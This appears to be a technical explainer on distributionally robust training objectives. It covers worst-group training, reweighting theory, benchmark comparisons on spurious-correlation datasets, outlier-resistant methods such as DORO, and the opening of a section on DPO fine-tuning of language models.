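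Zhai and colleagues avoid the zero-one result by choosing at random among several classifiers for each prediction. An example's expected loss can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose five classifiers are each right on 90% of examples, and no example is misclassified by more than one of them. Choosing among them with equal probability gives an average error of 10%, but the expected shortfall at 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for each classifier alone. A majority vote of the same five would do better still, since it would make no errors.

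Zhai and colleagues' method trains each new classifier with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, then chooses the probability of using each classifier. At small α, it had a much lower expected shortfall of errors than ordinary training on COMPAS and three image datasets, but it was less accurate on the majority. Zhai and colleagues also warn that people could exploit the randomness, for instance by applying for a credit card repeatedly until a classifier approves them.

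Holland tested several objectives on four image datasets, training neural networks from scratch and choosing each method's settings by validation accuracy. For tilted training, the chosen setting was always t = 0, which is ordinary training. For Cressie–Read training with k = 2, the chosen radius was zero on two datasets and close to zero on a third. For expected shortfall, the chosen α averaged between 0.54 and 0.86, but test accuracy was essentially the same for all methods. Every method reached nearly perfect training accuracy with some settings.

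## Neural networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example almost perfectly. If every loss is between 0 and ε, then so is every coherent risk measure of the losses, because these measures are monotone and the risk of a constant loss is that constant. A network with a loss of at most 0.001 on every example is therefore within 0.001 of the minimum for the average loss, expected shortfall at every level, the worst case over every f-divergence ball and the worst-group loss. Many networks reach such low losses but behave very differently from one another on new data, so the result of training depends on where it starts, how it proceeds and when it stops.

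### Worst-group training

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with named groups by minimising the worst-group loss, a method they call group DRO. This objective is coherent but not law-invariant, so the zero-one argument from the previous section does not apply.

Each of their three tasks has a spurious cue, a feature that usually accompanies a label in the training data but does not determine it.

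| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

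Each combination of label and cue is a group, so there are four groups in each image task and six in the language task. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, which match the type of bird in 95% of the training images. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text.

The next table gives the accuracy on the worst group of test examples in percent, with ordinary training first and worst-group training second.

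| Dataset | Standard settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 → 76.9 | 21.3 → 84.6 | 6.7 → 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 → 41.1 | 37.8 → 86.7 | 25.0 → 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 → 66.4 | not reported | 66.0 → 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that worst-group training brings no improvement in this case. The results on CelebA and MultiNLI are consistent with this conclusion, but on Waterbirds worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy by 17 percentage points.

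The strong penalty on large parameters is 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. Early stopping ends training after one pass through the images or three through the text. Either way, the network can no longer fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for worst-group training. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI.

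These comparisons exaggerate the benefit, because the same regularisation makes ordinary training worse. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately and included a simpler method that draws examples from every group equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Worst-group training |
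|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

Worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy by 28, 41 and 11 points on the three tasks and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Equal sampling achieved more than 85% of the worst-group gain on the image tasks. On MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training, because some groups are harder to fit than others and equal weights do not adjust for this.

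For neural networks, there may be no fixed group weights that lead to the worst-group solution. Suppose model A has losses 0 and 1 on two groups, model B has losses 1 and 0, and model C has a loss of 0.6 on both. C has the lowest worst-group loss. But either A or B always has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, whatever the weights, so minimising a weighted average never selects C. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, and prove that suitable weights always exist if the losses are convex and the parameters and uncertainty set meet standard conditions. Finding those weights still requires solving the worst-case problem.

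Small groups remain easier to overfit even with strong regularisation. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's average loss before taking the maximum, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. At C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, which has 56 training examples, and 0.03 for the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

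The named groups don't have to be exactly right. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Training on the resulting 64 groups gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

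### Updating the group weights

The algorithm for worst-group training resembles the adversary described earlier that samples hard examples, but it keeps one weight for each group instead of one for each example. The weights start equal, and each step does the following:

1. Choose a group at random, with equal probabilities, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(sℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and s is a step size, then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
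3. Move θ against the example's gradient multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose there are two groups, s is 0.1, and the first example has a loss of 3. Its group's weight then rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Over many steps, a group with high losses gains weight, and the model then improves on it faster.

For given group weights, the expected step is proportional to the weighted gradient over the whole dataset. The weights carry over from one step to the next, so the method avoids the bias of choosing new worst-case weights for each batch. An earlier algorithm switched to whichever group had the highest average loss, but Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They prove that if the losses are convex and θ is averaged over T steps, the expected gap between its worst-group loss and the lowest possible worst-group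 loss shrinks as 1/√T.

### Why reweighting can end at the ordinary solution

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies all methods that repeatedly assign weights to the training examples and follow the weighted gradient. These include fixed weights, expected shortfall, chi-square training and worst-group training.

The simplest result concerns linear regression with squared error and more parameters than examples. If no input is a linear combination of the others and the training error falls to zero, the final model depends only on the inputs, their target values and the starting point, not on the weights given to the training examples.

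For example, take two inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with target values 3 and 0, and start with all three parameters θ at zero. The gradient of each squared error is a multiple of its input, so θ always has the form (a, b, a + b). To fit both examples we need 2a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2 and b = −1. Gradient descent therefore ends at θ = (2, −1, 1) under every weighting for which it fits both examples, even if one example has 100 times the weight of the other. The parameters (3, 0, 0) also fit perfectly, but gradient descent cannot reach them from zero.

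A very wide network behaves similarly because its parameters hardly move from their starting values, so it stays close to a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients at the start of training. Zhai and colleagues prove that, as the width grows, the difference between the predictions of the reweighted and ordinary networks tends to zero at every test point of bounded size.

The proof needs several assumptions:

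- The network is fully connected and has a smooth activation function, which excludes the popular ReLU.
- The weights of its last layer start at zero, and the gradients for different examples are linearly independent.
- The learning rate is small and training never stops.
- The weight of every example settles at a positive value.

Expected shortfall can violate the last assumption because it gives zero weight to examples whose loss is below its threshold. The linear regression result still applies if the training error reaches zero.

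Classification differs because the logistic loss is never exactly zero, so the parameters keep growing. At large margins, multiplying an example's loss by 10 has about the same effect as subtracting log 10, or 2.3, from its margin, and this shift becomes negligible as the margins grow without limit. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues prove that reweighting methods whose weights settle at positive values converge in direction to the max-margin classifier, as ordinary training does. This classifier makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

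Regularisation changes these conclusions substantially only if it prevents the network from fitting the training data closely. For wide networks with squared error, if the regularised training loss falls below ε, the predictions stay within a constant times √ε of the ordinary network's.

The corresponding theorem for logistic loss is weaker. It guarantees the same predicted class as the max-margin model only where that model's score exceeds a constant times 1/√(−log 2ε). Lowering ε from 0.01 to one millionth reduces this threshold by only 45%.

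Zhai and colleagues illustrate their results with six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, and a linear model with 784 parameters. When trained with squared error, the model converged to the same parameters under ordinary training, equal group weights and worst-group training. Adding a weak penalty did not change this. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the training losses stayed above zero and the three methods produced different models.

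With the logistic loss, the parameter directions were still 0.06 apart after 10 million passes, when the gradients became too small for the computer to represent. Training can therefore fail to reach the theoretical limit even in a tiny problem. This may also help explain the 17-point gain on Waterbirds, where both networks classified every training image correctly but trained for only 300 passes.

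### Losses for which the weights matter

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem in classification to the shape of the logistic loss, which falls exponentially as the margin grows. They instead use a loss that falls like 1/mᵅ at a large margin m, where α here is a positive exponent. At α = 1, multiplying the loss by 10 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, which is a large change however big the margin is.

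The final direction of a linear classifier then depends on the weights. If the inputs are perpendicular and of equal length, the final margins at α = 1 are proportional to the cube roots of the weights, so an example with weight 8 gets twice the margin of one with weight 1. To balance a class against another with 10 times as many examples, each example in the smaller class needs 10 times the margin, which requires a weight of 1,000 instead of the usual importance weight of 10.

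Wang and colleagues study two clusters of data with far more dimensions than examples. They prove that with cubed weights, the error on balanced test data can tend to zero in cases where the max-margin classifier's error stays above 1/8.

They also trained neural networks on two tasks, continuing after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. One task was to distinguish cats from dogs with ten times as many cats in the training data, and the other used 2% of the CelebA training set. Weighting had little effect with cross-entropy but raised accuracy with the new loss, which outperformed cross-entropy by up to 9%. Larger weights than usual raised accuracy further.

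With weights, early stopping improved the results for both losses. The new loss then had a statistically significant advantage only on cats and dogs, so much of its benefit comes from making weights effective without early stopping. Zhai and colleagues note the same pattern in methods that adjust a classifier's scores for small groups. Multiplying the scores changes the final classifier, while adding a constant changes only the course of training.

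### Retraining only the last layer

A network trained on Waterbirds learns features of both birds and backgrounds, and its last layer determines how much weight each gets. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes deep feature reweighting (DFR), which corrects only this layer. DFR trains the whole network as usual, fixes the features, and fits a new last layer on a much smaller dataset in which every group is equally common. The background does not help predict the label in this dataset, so the new layer should give it little weight.

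Retraining the last layer works only if the features contain the information needed for classification. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) tested the method after removing the minority groups from the data used to learn the features, and performance dropped. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

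### Comparisons with ordinary training

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. The table shows worst-group accuracy when no group labels were available for training or model selection. Without those labels, worst-group training treats each class as a group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | Average of all 12 |
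|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| Expected shortfall | 75.5 | 60.2 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 57.8 |
| Worst-class training | 73.1 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 70.0 | 74.1 | 66.8 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

Expected shortfall, the only law-invariant objective in the table apart from the average loss, did worse than ordinary training on 7 of the 12 datasets. Worst-class training gained 4.6 points on average, but 60% of that gain came from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and the average gain on the other 11 datasets was 2.0 points. Sampling the classes equally did almost as well, which suggests that balancing the classes mattered more than guarding against the worst case.

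The Waterbirds result may overstate how well last-layer retraining works. In the dataset's validation images, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. If the last layer was fitted to these images, balancing the classes also balanced the groups, without any group labels.

The gains also depend on the kind of distribution shift. Fitting the classifier to balanced data while keeping the ordinary features added 8.1 points on datasets with spurious cues and 11.9 on those with rare classes. It added nothing where only an attribute was rare, and lost 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes absent from training. Zhai and colleagues cite two other large benchmarks, DomainBed and WILDS, where in most cases no such method improved on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

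Better ordinary training can remove much of the specialised methods' advantage. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) includes a stronger ordinary baseline that uses no group labels. The baseline's worst-group accuracy averages 69.4% on eight of the datasets above, compared with 61.5% for Yang and colleagues' ordinary training, 66.5% for their worst-class training and 70.1% for last-layer retraining. On CheXpert, it reached 75.6%, about the same as the specialised methods. Those methods might also improve with the stronger baseline's training, so they may still be useful.

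Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy, but it can still be far below average accuracy. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) tested ordinary linear classifiers on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. With a large version of CLIP, average accuracy was 97.6% on Waterbirds and 94.7% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 65.9% and 28.3%, respectively.

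The evidence on tabular data is similar. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the pretrained model TabICL had an average worst-group accuracy of 66.8% without special training against shifts. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, reached 66.1%, and an ordinary neural network reached 63.7%.

Group information still matters in recent comparisons. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that worst-case training without groups sometimes did worse than ordinary training, with worst-group accuracy close to zero. Worst-group training did better but typically lowered average accuracy, and it assumes that the data within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical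 Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably.

### How much comes from choosing the model

Published gains usually come from both a new objective and settings chosen for the worst group. The experiments by Sagawa and colleagues partly separate the two. On CelebA, worst-group training with standard settings did not improve worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, and tuning ordinary training for the worst group added 6.7 points, but doing both added 47.8. The same three gains were 0.7, 0.7 and 12.0 points on MultiNLI, and 16.9, 3.7 and 31.4 on Waterbirds. Tuning includes the strength of the penalty and the stopping time, so most of the gain came from combining the objective with settings that prevent a perfect fit.

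Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the stopping rule on six datasets. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. The 13.2-point difference between the rules is almost three times the average gain from worst-class training and twice the average gain from last-layer retraining. Their main comparison used the worst-class rule for every method, so the gains there do not come from different stopping rules. If a study used one rule for its own method and another for ordinary training, a large reported gain could easily come mainly from the rule.

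Tuning a model by worst-group accuracy is harder when the validation set has the same group proportions as the training data. A random sample of 1,199 Waterbirds images with those proportions would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single error would change that group's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues made their validation set more balanced, and they warn that tuning would otherwise be noisier.

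*ProME* (2026) lists four methods that train without group labels but need labelled validation groups to choose a model, and three others, including DFR, that can also use these groups for fitting. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that many evaluations assume the validation set identifies all the relevant groups. A developer who has overlooked a group cannot use the validation set to choose a model that protects it. Yang and colleagues found that high worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, so it can also come with more false alarms.

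## Mislabelled and corrupted examples

So far, "robust" has meant protected against distribution shift. Statisticians more often use it to mean resistant to outliers, so that a few corrupted examples barely change the result. The two goals conflict because protecting against shift gives more weight to examples with high losses, and mislabelled examples usually have high losses.

In the running example, suppose a wrong label raises the largest loss from 6 to 60. The mean rises from 2 to 7.4, and expected shortfall at 0.2 rises from 5 to 32. In general, raising the largest of N losses by Δ leaves the median unchanged, raises the mean by Δ/N, and raises expected shortfall at α by Δ/(αN), provided the tail contains at least one whole example.

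A corrupted label also shifts the fitted model. Suppose we predict a single number θ under squared error for ten examples whose true value is 0, but the dataset lists one of them as 10. Minimising the average loss gives θ = 1. Minimising expected shortfall at 0.2 gives θ = 5, because for θ between 0 and 5 the tail consists of the corrupted example and one of the others, and their average loss falls as θ rises to 5.

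### Qualitative robustness

The statistician Frank Hampel called an estimate qualitatively robust if a small enough change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, for all sufficiently large samples. In the usual version of this definition, moving a small share of the probability counts as a small change no matter how far it moves.

The mean fails this test. If we replace a share δ of the losses with 1/δ², the change in the data becomes negligible as δ falls to 0, but the mean rises by about 1/δ. A law-invariant coherent measure is never below the mean, so it also grows without limit. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) studied the procedure of estimating a loss distribution and then computing its risk, and found a conflict between subadditivity and robustness in Hampel's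 sense. For example, they found that value at risk computed from historical data gives a procedure more resistant to outliers than expected shortfall does.

The conflict depends on losses having no upper limit. If every loss lies between 0 and B, corrupting a share δ of the data changes the mean by at most δB and expected shortfall at α by at most δB/α. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one confident prediction on a mislabelled example can produce a very large loss.

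Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object that Hampel's test favours risk measures that ignore the tail. Two distributions can be close in Hampel's sense and have completely different tails, and misjudging the tail can mean dramatically underestimating risk. They also consider the division into robust and non-robust measures artificial, because it puts the ordinary mean in the same class as the most cautious coherent measure.

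Their alternative adds the difference between the two distributions' averages of |x|ᵖ/p to the usual distance, so that moving a little probability very far no longer counts as a small change. It also requires the distributions being compared to have uniformly controlled tails. A larger p gives distant outliers more weight in the distance, which makes the test easier for a risk measure to pass. The index of qualitative robustness is 1 divided by the infimum of the values of p at which the measure passes. For a law-invariant convex measure, this infimum is also the lowest p ≥ 1 for which a finite p-th moment guarantees a finite risk.

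The mean and expected shortfall both have index 1, the highest possible for these measures. The worst case over a chi-square ball requires a finite variance, so its index is 1/2. The worst case over a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball requires a finite exponential moment, which a finite pth moment does not guarantee for any p, so its index is 0. For the Cressie–Read family with k between 1 and 2, the index is 1/k*, the same exponent that limits how fast the worst-case loss can be learned from n examples.

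The index does not measure the size of the effect. Expected shortfall has index 1 at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.001, although a sufficiently rare outlier has 500 times as much influence at α = 0.001. The next table therefore also gives the largest total weight that the worst distribution can put on 1% of the examples when each uncertainty set is just large enough to protect every group with a fifth of the data.

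| Objective | Index | Highest weight on 1% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1% |
| Expected shortfall at 0.2 | 1 | 5% |
| Chi-square ball of radius 4 | 1/2 | 21% |
| KL ball of radius log 5 | 0 | 50% |

If 1% of the labels are wrong and their losses are high enough, half of the weight in KL training can go to them.

### Evidence that outliers disrupt training

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that expected-shortfall and chi-square training gave poor and unstable results on real datasets. To find the cause, they trained a two-layer network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, and measured accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training while their training and test losses fell steadily. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the optimisation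 was working and that outliers caused the poor, unstable results.

To test this, the researchers trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated the process five times with a new model each time. On the remaining 4,049 examples, expected-shortfall and chi-square training became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but the other two methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

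The label flips are good evidence that wrong labels harm these methods more than they harm ordinary training. The removal test is harder to interpret, because the fifth of the data it removed was chosen by loss alone. Ordinary training is right on only about 69% of COMPAS test examples, so many of the people removed may have had correct labels that their features could not predict. The steady losses are also inconclusive. A model can lower its worst-case surrogate loss without making fewer errors, so accuracy could fluctuate even with perfect labels.

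### Discarding the highest losses first

DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) discards a share ε of the examples with the highest losses and computes the worst-case loss on the rest. Formally, it takes the lowest worst-case loss over all ways of removing a share ε of the training distribution. In the running example, ε = 0.1 removes the largest loss. The expected shortfall at 0.2 of the other nine losses is (4 + 0.8 × 3)/1.8 = 3.56, whether the largest loss was 6 or 60. In the example with one value listed as 10, DORO's minimum is at the correct answer, θ = 0.

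This objective is law-invariant but not coherent. Suppose one loss is 10 on the first of ten examples and 0 elsewhere, and another is 10 on the second and 0 elsewhere. DORO discards the only positive value of each loss, so both have a risk of 0. Their sum is 10 on two examples, and DORO discards only one of them, so the risk of the sum is 10/1.8 = 5.56. Discarding the largest losses makes DORO resistant to outliers but breaks subadditivity, so convex losses no longer guarantee a convex objective.

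The algorithm works on batches:

1. Draw n examples, compute their losses, and discard the εn highest, rounded down.
2. Find the threshold η that minimises the dual formula for expected shortfall or chi-square on the remaining losses.
3. Hold η fixed and take one gradient step on the model's parameters.

Because of the rounding, a batch needs at least 200 examples before the algorithm discards anything at ε = 0.005.

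The guarantee assumes that a share 1 − ε of the training data comes from the clean distribution and the rest from any distribution. It compares the exact minimiser of the DORO objective with the best model for the clean data. Let σ be the 2k-th root of the clean average of ℓ²ᵏ, where ℓ is the minimiser's loss. The minimiser's expected shortfall on clean data then exceeds the best model's by at most a constant times σε^(1 − 1/(2k)). For chi-square, the exponent is only 1/2 − 1/(2k), and k must be above 1. This difference agrees with the table above, where a small share ε of the data can get weight ε/α under expected shortfall but about √(rε) under a chi-square ball of radius r. Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve better exponents for all distributions.

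At realistic settings the bound can be too loose to be useful. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gives the constant for expected shortfall as 4/α. With k = 1, α = 0.2 and 1% corruption, the bound is 2σ. If the clean losses are those of the running example, σ is 2.68 and the bound is 5.4, which is more than the expected shortfall itself, 5. For losses that never exceed B, letting k grow gives a more useful bound of 0.2B.

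A second theorem of Zhai and colleagues shows that the worst group's clean loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and a term proportional to σ√ε/α. Without corruption, the same loss is at most the expected shortfall itself.

### Results on three datasets

The experiments used the COMPAS and CelebA datasets and CivilComments, a collection of 269,038 online comments for training a model to recognise toxic ones. CelebA and CivilComments each had 16 overlapping groups. The table gives the percentage test accuracy on the worst group.

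| Dataset | Ordinary | Expected shortfall | With DORO | Chi-square | With DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on the method it modifies in all six comparisons. The gain of 5.7 points for expected shortfall on CelebA is clearly larger than the variation between runs, but the gain of 0.6 points for chi-square is well within it. Zhai and colleagues write that DORO also raised average accuracy throughout, but in their results it fell from 83.9% to 82.2% for chi-square training on CelebA. Ordinary training reached 95.0% there, so protecting the worst group substantially reduced average accuracy with or without DORO.

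Training was steadier with DORO than with expected shortfall alone, but less steady than ordinary training. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average test accuracy across passes through the data was 11.5 points for expected shortfall alone, 4.0 with DORO and 0.7 for ordinary training. For worst-group accuracy, it was 21.5, 16.8 and 8.6.

Chi-square training is sensitive partly because of the radius. Zhai and colleagues use the same radius as Hashimoto and colleagues, which is larger than necessary. At α = 0.2, it raises the maximum weight that 1% of the examples can receive from 21% to 41%. A smaller radius might have removed some of the instability without discarding any data.

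Hashimoto and colleagues had left open whether one method can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers, and Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a method that can. But they chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They also tried choosing models by the lowest expected shortfall or the lowest DORO objective, which need no group labels, and found neither satisfactory. DORO has one more setting to tune than the methods it modifies, so it depends at least as much as they do on a good way to choose models.

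### Corruption before training, shift afterwards

Li and colleagues separate corruption from distribution shift by when each occurs. Before training, an adversary inspects N examples drawn from a clean distribution and replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary data. After training, the model is used on a distribution that may differ from the clean one by a limited amount. The problem should reduce to ordinary outlier-resistant learning if there is no shift, and to ordinary distributionally robust optimisation if there is no corruption.

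Several earlier methods instead enlarge the uncertainty set around the corrupted data until it contains the clean distribution. The worst case is then an upper bound on the clean loss, but it gives outliers more weight. Suppose the set contains every distribution we can get by removing up to a tenth of the data. With the corrupted losses of the running example, the worst case comes from removing a loss of 0 and keeping the 60, which raises the mean from 7.4 to 8.2. Removing the 60 instead would lower the mean to 1.56.

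Li and colleagues limit the shift by Wasserstein-1 distance, the lowest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. They consider linear models with parameters θ and losses that are convex in the prediction, with slope at most ζ, such as the logistic loss. If only the features can move, the worst case over a ball of radius ρ equals

average clean loss + ρζ‖θ‖,

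for a norm that depends on how the distance between features is defined. Protection against the shift becomes a penalty on the parameters, so it does not increase the weight of any example. What remains is to minimise an average despite the corruption.

Each example contributes its features times the slope of its loss to the gradient of this average. Their algorithm estimates similar sums with an outlier-resistant mean:

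1. Start with equal weights on all contributions.
2. Compute their weighted mean and find the direction in which they vary most.
3. Lower the weights of those farthest from the mean in that direction.
4. Repeat until the filter has removed more than twice the share of corruption it allows for.

The resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times σζ‖θ*‖√ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the clean features in any direction and θ* is the best model. Reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% therefore halves the error bound. With d features, the method needs about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and the error bound does not grow with d. Li and colleagues leave neural networks and other uncertainty sets to future work. They consider f-divergence balls potentially counterproductive because these can amplify the effect of outliers.

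### A case where DORO fails

At α = 1, DORO gives no protection against shifts, and with squared error it should reduce to outlier-resistant estimation of a mean. Li and colleagues show that it can fail even at this task. Their clean data come from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and the outliers all lie along the first axis at distance √d from the origin. Nearly all clean points are also about √d from the origin, so distance from the origin does not distinguish the outliers.

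With d = 10,000 and 10% outliers at 100 on the first axis, the ordinary mean of the corrupted data is at 10 on that axis. The outliers' squared distance from this mean is 90² = 8,100, compared with about 10,100 for a typical clean point, so DORO discards only clean points. The outliers now make up a ninth of the remaining data, and the estimate moves to about 11 and stays there.

The objective is also at fault here, although Li and colleagues describe this as a failure of the algorithm. At the estimate of 11, the retained points have an average squared distance of about 9,850. Discarding exactly the outliers and returning the true mean would give 10,000, so even a perfect optimiser would choose a wrong estimate. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Zhai and colleagues, because σ in their bound is the size of a typical loss, here about 10,000, which makes the bound too weak to exclude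 the error.

The feature-based filter handles these data easily. The outliers raise the variance along the first axis from 1 to about 900, so the filter finds that direction immediately.

### Rare groups and wrong labels

Every law-invariant objective, including DORO, weights examples by their losses alone. If a recording of a rare dialect and a recording with a wrong transcript have the same loss, the objective treats them identically, although a developer would want to give the first more weight and remove the second.

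On CelebA with α = 0.2, DORO's worst-group accuracy was highest when it discarded 0.5% of the examples, and discarding more eventually lowered it. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. Discarding 0.5% removes about 800 training images, and the smallest group has only about 1,300, or 0.8% of the total. If that group has the highest losses, more than half of it could be discarded. High loss can also stop being a sign of a wrong label, because a large network eventually fits the wrong labels and their losses fall to nearly zero.

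Features can help if they reveal a pattern in the losses. A model can learn that high losses occur mostly on recordings with certain sounds, and we can test whether this also holds for recordings it was not trained on. Random labelling errors would not produce such a pattern. But unusual features alone are not evidence of corruption. If the 10% of points at 100 in the previous example were a real group, the filter of Li and colleagues would still remove them. Their guarantee would still hold, because including the group in the clean data raises σ from 1 to 30, which also raises the error bound.

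Labelling an example again gives more direct evidence of whether its label is wrong. Suppose there are two classes and each annotator independently makes a mistake 5% of the time. A second annotator then confirms 95% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the highest-loss examples have wrong labels, a label that the second annotator confirms has a 95% chance of being correct. Relabelling only the 800 CelebA images with the highest losses would take far less work than relabelling all 162,770.

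This works only if the mistakes are independent. Annotators who all misunderstand a dialect will confirm each other's errors, and Zhai and colleagues note that biased people may have labelled both CelebA and CivilComments. Two annotators comparing a language model's answers may also disagree because their preferences differ, without either being wrong.

A small dataset with verified labels can show whether discarding examples helps. The researchers could see the fall in worst-group accuracy on CelebA only because they had group labels for evaluation. As with the Waterbirds validation images, a small random sample would contain too few examples from the smallest group, so the verified dataset has to include extra ones. Whoever builds it therefore has to know which groups to look for.

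## Fine-tuning language models

Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model by training it further to make its answers more useful or less harmful. The loss depends on two random quantities, the user's prompt and the response the model samples. A risk measure can apply to either one, and the choice determines what the objective protects against.

Suppose a harmful response has a loss of 10 and any other response a loss of 0. Model A responds harmfully to each prompt 10% of the time. Model B always responds harmfully to a fixed 10% of prompts and never to the rest. Both have an average loss of 1. If we average the loss over the responses to each prompt and then take expected shortfall at 0.1 over the prompts, A scores 1 and B scores 10. If we take expected shortfall over the responses to each prompt and then average over the prompts, A scores 10 and B scores 1. If we pool the responses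 to all prompts and take expected shortfall once, both score 10.

Applying a risk measure over prompts, or over training examples in general, protects against a change in who asks or who judges the answers, while applying it over responses protects against rare bad outputs on the usual prompts. In the second case, the reference distribution is the model's own distribution of responses, so it changes during training.

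### A shift in who judges

A preference dataset consists of comparisons. Each has a prompt, two responses, and a label for the one an annotator preferred. The usual assumption is that annotators prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is an unknown reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The aim is a model π with a high expected reward, minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The best such model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a)e^(r(a)/β), so

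r(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The constant cancels in r(a) − r(b). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs no separate reward model. If a is the preferred response, it trains on the loss −log σ(m), where

m = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)).

This is the logistic loss with margin m. Before training starts, every margin is 0 and every comparison has a loss of log 2.

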